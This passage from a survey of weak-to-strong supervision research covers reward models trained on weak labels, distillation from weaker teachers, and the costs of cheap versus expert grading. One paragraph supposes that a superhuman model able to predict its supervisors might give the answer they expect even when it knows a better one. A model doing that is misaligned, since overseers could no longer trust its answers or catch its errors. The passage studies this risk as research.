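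The gains grew when each student became the next student's teacher. At the end of such a chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of puzzles. OLMo2-13B still scored 13 points lower with trusted labels than with correct ones, which is a reason for caution.

### Reward models and changing preferences

Predicting people's preferences was the hardest of the three tasks Burns and colleagues studied, and a reward model usually has to judge responses unlike those it learned from. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models trained on labels from weaker models judge such responses. It used six public collections of comparisons, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with different prompts, raters and instructions. Students with 8 billion parameters learned from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion. The researchers tested each student on the collection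 it had trained on and on the other two in the same category.

One Llama student beat its teacher by 3.09 percentage points on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons but only equalled it on a collection called RAIL. That was not typical. With plain training, students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar collections and in nine of 12 on the collections they were trained on.

Students were on average 1.01 points less accurate than strong models trained on correct labels when tested on their own collection, and 6.37 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those 6.37 points to the weak labels; the rest remained even when the labels from the original collection were correct. Paying for better labels of the same kind would therefore have closed less than a fifth of the gap on unfamiliar collections, while comparisons from more varied sources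 might have closed more.

They also tried to protect what the student had learned in pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representation of a response moves too far from the original model's. ANCHOR reduced the deficit on unfamiliar collections from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part of it due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. It did not help everywhere, and one Qwen student trained with it was still 2.61 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

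### Learning from how the teacher changed

A weak teacher can also guide a student while the student writes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With a weaker teacher, this can make the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME from 56.7% to about 50% when the teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 51.3%.

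Their alternative uses the difference between the teacher and its own earlier self. The teacher had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning, and they kept copies from before and after. The reward for choosing the word $v$ after the text $s$ is

$$r(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v|s) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v|s)$$

If reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of "check" from 0.1 to 0.3, the student's reward for that word is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If it lowered the probability of "so" from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is −0.69. Many of the small model's errors from limited capacity are present both before and after reinforcement learning, so they largely cancel, as shared mistakes do in pairs of weak answers. A penalty keeps the student near its starting point, because the comparison becomes unreliable for text that neither copy of the small model would write.

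With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 56.7% to 63.1% and a Qwen3-4B student from 72.5% to 77.6%, although both started ahead of the teacher. The gain the paper emphasises most, from 48.3% to 58.3%, is weaker evidence because that student started behind the teacher.

Training the small model and transferring the improvement to the large one took about half as much computing as training the large model directly, and led to higher accuracy for the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps took about 320 hours on 32 graphics processors for the 7-billion-parameter model and 160 hours for the small one. The transfer took another four hours on eight processors.

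*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's change more cautiously. The student practises with an automatic check of its answers, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. At each word, the method splits the student's update into a part along the direction in which the teacher changed and a part at right angles to it, and enlarges only the first. If the check rewards moving in the opposite direction from the teacher, the method enlarges that movement too, though more gradually at first. The teacher therefore affects how fast the student learns, but the check still determines what counts as an improvement. Students with 8 billion parameters matched their 4-billion-parameter teachers in 33–67% fewer updates than with GRPO, and then surpassed them.

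Neither method removes the need for correct answers. Feng and colleagues' teacher learned from automatically checked answers, and Park and colleagues use such checks for both teacher and student. Their results show that a smaller model can pass on an improvement with little compute, but the original improvement still required a reliable reward.

### When nobody can check the labels

The same dependence on correct answers is the main objection to this line of research. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. They found that students often improved at first and then began to copy their teachers' mistakes, sometimes before seeing every example once. Using correct labels to stop training at the best point would have recovered another 15 percentage points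 of the gap on language questions. A developer whose model exceeds every available judge could not use correct labels to choose methods or stopping points.

Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's. A large language model learns to predict what people will say from a lot of human writing, but its pretraining doesn't train it to predict one particular small model. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding the teacher's label to the end of every question, so that the student could match the label by repeating it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. A superhuman model that could predict its supervisors equally well might learn to give the answer they would give, even if it had a better one.

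Adding supervisors would not necessarily reveal this, because supervisors who share a mistake agree with one another. Li and Cai prove the point with two teachers whose labels fit two different sets of correct answers equally well. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has a mean squared error 1 higher than that teacher's if one set is correct, and 3 lower if the other is. The inputs, labels and trained students are identical in both cases, so a developer cannot determine from them whether the training helped.

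The best reply is that very few correct labels may be enough to decide how much weight to give each teacher. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed depends on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student. With five teachers, there are at most four unknown quantities to estimate. A developer could get the correct labels by paying for a slow, thorough investigation of a small sample, or by waiting until it becomes clear which answers were right.

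Correct answers to other questions can also help. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their predictor for general knowledge on one collection of multiple-choice questions and used it on five others, where 98% of the labels it selected were correct. Transfer was less reliable in mathematics, where a predictor trained on an easier collection was used on a harder one and 69% of the labels it selected were correct. Transfer was also less reliable when the form of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

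This reply works when correct answers are expensive, and the experiments are good evidence for that case. It is weaker when nobody can check even a sample, because success on questions people can answer may not carry over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tested for such carryover by training models on correct labels for easy examples only. On language questions, large models often did well on the harder examples too. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse.

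## How to divide a budget between cheap and expensive supervision

A developer who can buy some correct answers has to decide how many to buy and how much to spend on cheaper substitutes. That decision depends on the cost of training on the labels as well as their price. When a language model learns by practising long tasks, training can cost much more than the supervision.

### Why a cheap task can be a bad bargain

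In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) used this point to argue against cheap supervision. They worked at Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that makes training environments and graders for AI developers.

Their calculation starts with the length of an attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, an established programming test, a model produced about 20,000 tokens per task. By August 2025, the newest training tasks took about 100,000. Lengths had been growing fivefold each year, so they assumed 500,000 for the year ahead. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the retail price of xAI's Grok 4, because a developer that uses its processors for training can't use them to serve paying customers. An attempt then costs $7.50, and a group of 64 attempts costs $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400.

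A developer that saves a few hundred dollars on a task may therefore waste a much larger sum on computing, which Erdil and colleagues compare to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. Suppose a poor task costs $100, a good one costs $1,000, and computing adds $2,400 to each. The totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the good task is the better buy if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If computing added only $100, the totals would be $200 and $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least 5.5 times as much from the good task to justify the higher price.

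Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, AI developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected developers to move away from tasks that were generated automatically or written by large numbers of low-paid contractors. Mechanize stood to gain if developers believed this, but the numbers can be checked independently.

The assumed price per token probably overstates the developer's cost, because retail prices include a profit margin and a developer can't always sell its spare capacity. If running the model costs a third of the retail price, the $2,400 per task becomes $800. Many tasks also need far fewer than 500,000 tokens per attempt. At the full retail price, a task costs $480 with 100,000 tokens per attempt and $96 with 20,000.

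An estimate discussed on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research puts the computing cost of a hard software task at only $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figure of 320 attempts is within that range, so the two estimates differ mostly in the cost per attempt. A reader replied that the estimate was 10 to 100 times too low, because training might take 100 updates with 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts in total. But a developer would normally spread those attempts over many tasks, so 10,000 looks like the count for a whole training run.

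Even if $2,400 is right, whether a task is worth thousands of dollars depends on how much better it is than a cheap one. Some cheap tasks are good, such as those from GitHub projects whose programmers had already written the tests. A developer can also try out cheap tasks before training on them. Eight attempts at $7.50 each cost $60, and if they all get the same grade, the developer can drop the task before spending the rest. But this would also remove some hard tasks that the model occasionally solves, and it wouldn't detect a grader that passes wrong answers.

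### What developers have paid since

About half a year after the forecast, Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. A typical task still cost less than Erdil and colleagues expected, though the most expensive ones came close. If the range refers to tasks that suppliers sell to several developers, exclusive rights at four to five times the price would cost $800 to $10,000, which fits the forecast better. The predicted move away from generated tasks is more doubtful, since DeepSeek trained V3.2 on more than 24,000 tasks extracted from GitHub.

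Later evidence is less direct. In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal of about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Mechanize had only about 35 people (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026), so the proposed price was more than $40 million per person. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August and Google completed the hiring deal in September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Google evidently values people who can build good tasks, but the deal doesn't show what it would pay for a task.

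Mercor trained a large open Qwen model on a fairly small set of 1,928 specialist-made tasks and reported that the model's success rate on 480 separate test tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29% (EconoTimes, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, 2026). At $200 to $2,000 each, the training tasks would cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor sells such tasks, and the reported result includes no comparison with cheap tasks bought for the same money.

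### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented prices illustrates how the cost of computing changes the choice. It covers only random errors.

Let $h = 1 - e_+ - e_-$, and assume that weak supervision needs $1/h^2$ times as many samples as accurate supervision, as the bound for random errors suggests. A weak sample costs $w$, a good one costs $g$, and training on either costs $c$. Here a sample is one task, and the developer makes up for errors by buying more tasks. Weak supervision is cheaper when

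$$\frac{w+c}{h^2} < g+c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w+c < h^2(g+c)$$

Suppose a weak task costs $5, a good one costs $100, and $h = 0.6$ (for example, because both error rates are 0.2). The developer then needs about 2.8 weak tasks to get as much learning as from one good task. The table gives the cost of that much learning.

| Computing per task | Weak supervision | Good supervision |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14 | $100 |
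| $10 | $42 | $110 |
| $48 | $147 | $148 |
| $480 | $1,347 | $580 |
| $2,400 | $6,681 | $2,500 |

If computing costs are ignored, weak supervision costs a seventh as much as good supervision. Once computing costs more than about $48 per task, good supervision is cheaper overall, although each task costs 20 times as much to buy. Above $56, it would be cheaper even if the weak tasks were free. The estimated computing cost of $10 to $1,000 per task spans both thresholds, so a developer would have to know its own costs to choose.

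If computing costs $2,400 per task, the $5 task is worth buying only if the weak grader's two error rates sum to less than 2%. The developer should be willing to pay up to about $4,300 for a good task instead, which is close to Mechanize's forecast. That limit depends on the weak grader's error rates, and falls to about $570 if they sum to only 10%.

For a robot, $c$ would also include machine time and the labour of resetting the scene, so accurate grades are worth more on a robot than in a simulator.

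Systematic errors make weak supervision look worse than the table suggests, because extra samples don't correct them. But the factor $1/h^2$ comes from an upper limit, so some learners may need fewer samples. The model also treats every sample as equally useful, however many the developer already has, so a mixture is never cheaper than the better of the two types alone. In practice, extra samples of the same kind usually become less useful.

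### Comparisons at equal cost

Training takes less computing when a model learns by imitation, because it processes each solution a few times instead of generating hundreds of attempts. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared a smaller and a larger model as sources of solutions for imitation. They used two Google models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, to generate solutions to competition mathematics problems. The smaller model needs about a third as much computing per solution, so they generated three solutions with it for every one from the larger model. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, then trained several models on each set for the same number of steps.

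At the lower of two budgets, the smaller model's data covered 11% more problems than the larger model's and contained 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Its solutions also reached the right answer by faulty reasoning at a 7% higher rate. Students trained on the smaller model's data still solved between 4% and 6% more test problems than those trained on the larger model's, and their reasoning was faulty no more often.

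The result reversed when both models wrote the same number of solutions. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers had preferred stronger models as teachers because earlier studies compared equal numbers of solutions rather than equal costs.

They repeated the test with two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. At August 2024 prices, one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. Flash solved 81% of the problems at least once in 35 attempts, while Pro solved 61% in a single attempt. Students trained on Flash's solutions solved 11% to 32% more test problems than those trained on Pro's. Training on five Flash solutions per problem, at a seventh of the price, also worked better than training on one from Pro. Pro's disadvantage from having only one attempt per problem would shrink with a larger budget. On easier school problems, one student already did equally well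 with data from either of Google's open models at the higher budget.

These comparisons used an accurate answer key to remove wrong solutions, so the cheap model supplied only the demonstrations, not the check on them. Without the key, more than 65% of the solutions from the two open models were wrong. Filtering with a language model as judge reduced that share to about 25%. With or without the judge, students did slightly better with the stronger model's data. With the Gemini models, Flash's data remained better. But without any checking, two of the three students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the larger number of wrong solutions among the 35.

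Splitting the budget evenly between the two open models produced worse results than the better single source for two of the three students, and slightly better results for the third.

### When a mixture works

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a clearer advantage for mixtures by using the two kinds of label in sequence. They trained Llama-3 8B to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language questions, first on weak labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and then on correct labels for other questions. To compare costs, they assigned hypothetical prices of $1 to a correct label and $0.10 to a weak one.

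The table gives the best average accuracy for each budget. The last column follows from the two prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With a very small budget, the developer can afford only a few dozen correct labels, which are too few for the model to learn the task, and several hundred weak ones work better. With $257, the developer can spend half on about 1,200 weak labels, enough for the model to learn most of what it can from weak labels, and the other half on 135 correct ones. With $4,097, the developer can buy enough correct labels to train the model on those alone, and buying weak ones only leaves less money for correct ones.

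The boundaries are approximate, since the accuracies vary by one to three points between runs. They also depend on the model. Training on 256 correct labels brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter Llama's ability on a set of exam questions, while even 1,024 did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. As models improve, cheap labels may be worth buying only for smaller budgets, at least on tasks the models already have the ability to do.

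Mallen and Belrose left out the cost of computing and the cost of making the weak labeller, a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels. At their prices, those labels would cost more than the largest budget in the table. Leaving out the cost of the labeller is reasonable if the small model stands for a cheap human labeller, but a developer that has to train its own should include it.

*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (September 2026) found a similar pattern with a different source of cheap data. The study trained simple classifiers to sort news articles by topic in African languages, and added existing labelled articles from other African languages. With 25 to 100 labels in the target language, adding these articles helped as much as having several times as many labels. Beyond a few hundred labels, the extra articles lowered accuracy, so the study recommends dropping them. It also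 describes a case where more computing replaced labels. A large model on a graphics processor needed about 40 labels to get roughly as close to its own best performance as the simple classifier got to its own with 400 labels on a laptop.

### Using experts to check cheap grades

A developer can also keep nearly all the supervision cheap and use experts to measure its errors. Suppose a cheap grader passes 70% of 10,000 attempts, and an expert regrades a random 200 of them. The grader had passed 140 of the 200, but the expert passes only 110. The grader is therefore about 15 percentage points too generous, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 attempts is 55%. In general,

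$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)$$

where $f$ is the cheap grade, $y$ is the expert's grade, $N$ is the number of attempts and $n$ is the number that the expert checks. The correction works for systematic errors too, because a random sample contains them in about the same proportion as the full set.

How much expert time this saves depends on how often the grader and the expert agree. If the grader wrongly passed 36 of the 200 attempts and wrongly failed 6, the saving is small, because the corrected estimate is only about as precise as one from 260 expert grades alone. If it wrongly passed only 5 and wrongly failed 5, the estimate would be as precise as one from about 900.

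Refining such methods also brings modest gains. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares two ways of combining a language model's labels with human ones for statistical analysis. One uses only the model's chosen label, and the other uses its probabilities. On a collection with five human judgements per sentence, using the probabilities saved 2% to 12% of the human judgements, depending on the model and the budget. On a collection of comments, using the probabilities saved up to about 5% of the human labels with one model but required 3% to 5% more with another.

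Experts can instead replace the labels that are most likely to be wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) keeps a model's label when the model is confident enough and sends the other items to experts. It uses a small sample of expert labels to set the confidence threshold that keeps the finished set below a chosen error rate. On a set of articles, GPT-4o saved about 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 8%. Choosing between the two models for each article saved about 42%, presumably because they were unreliable on different articles. So a second cheap grader with different weaknesses may be worth more than a slightly better version of the first.

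Mallen and Belrose tried a related method in training. After the model had learned from weak labels, they bought correct labels for the questions where its predictions were least certain. At a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the variation between runs. The method also delays training, because the experts can't start labeling until the model has been trained on the weak labels.

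An expert can also compare two AI outputs instead of fully labelling each one. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) gives each item a probability of receiving a full label, a comparison or neither, and sets these probabilities to make the final estimate as precise as possible within the budget. The method first needs a small labelled set that shows how informative each kind of judgement is.

A developer can sometimes tell from the cheap labels alone which labellers to trust. In tests with simulated labellers, Ghiasvand and colleagues trained their model for ten times as long as usual, and its estimate of the reliable labeller's accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 0.58 to the true value of 1.00. Its estimates for the labellers who answered almost at random stayed at zero. A developer could then give more work to the reliable labeller without paying for an audit.

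Experts have to check some cases at random to find mistakes that all the cheap graders share. A sensor that can't detect the kerb reports the same confidence for a car parked on the pavement as for one parked in the bay, so a developer that asked experts to check only the low-confidence cases would never find the mistake.

In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to repeat the checks as the policy changes, as Ye and Benton did. If an expert takes 20 minutes per attempt and costs the developer $67.50 an hour, checking 200 random attempts costs $4,500. That is less than the cost of computing for two tasks by Mechanize's estimate, so a developer that trains on thousands of long tasks can easily afford many such checks. For a developer whose tasks use only $10 of computing each, one check would cost as much as the computing for 450 tasks.
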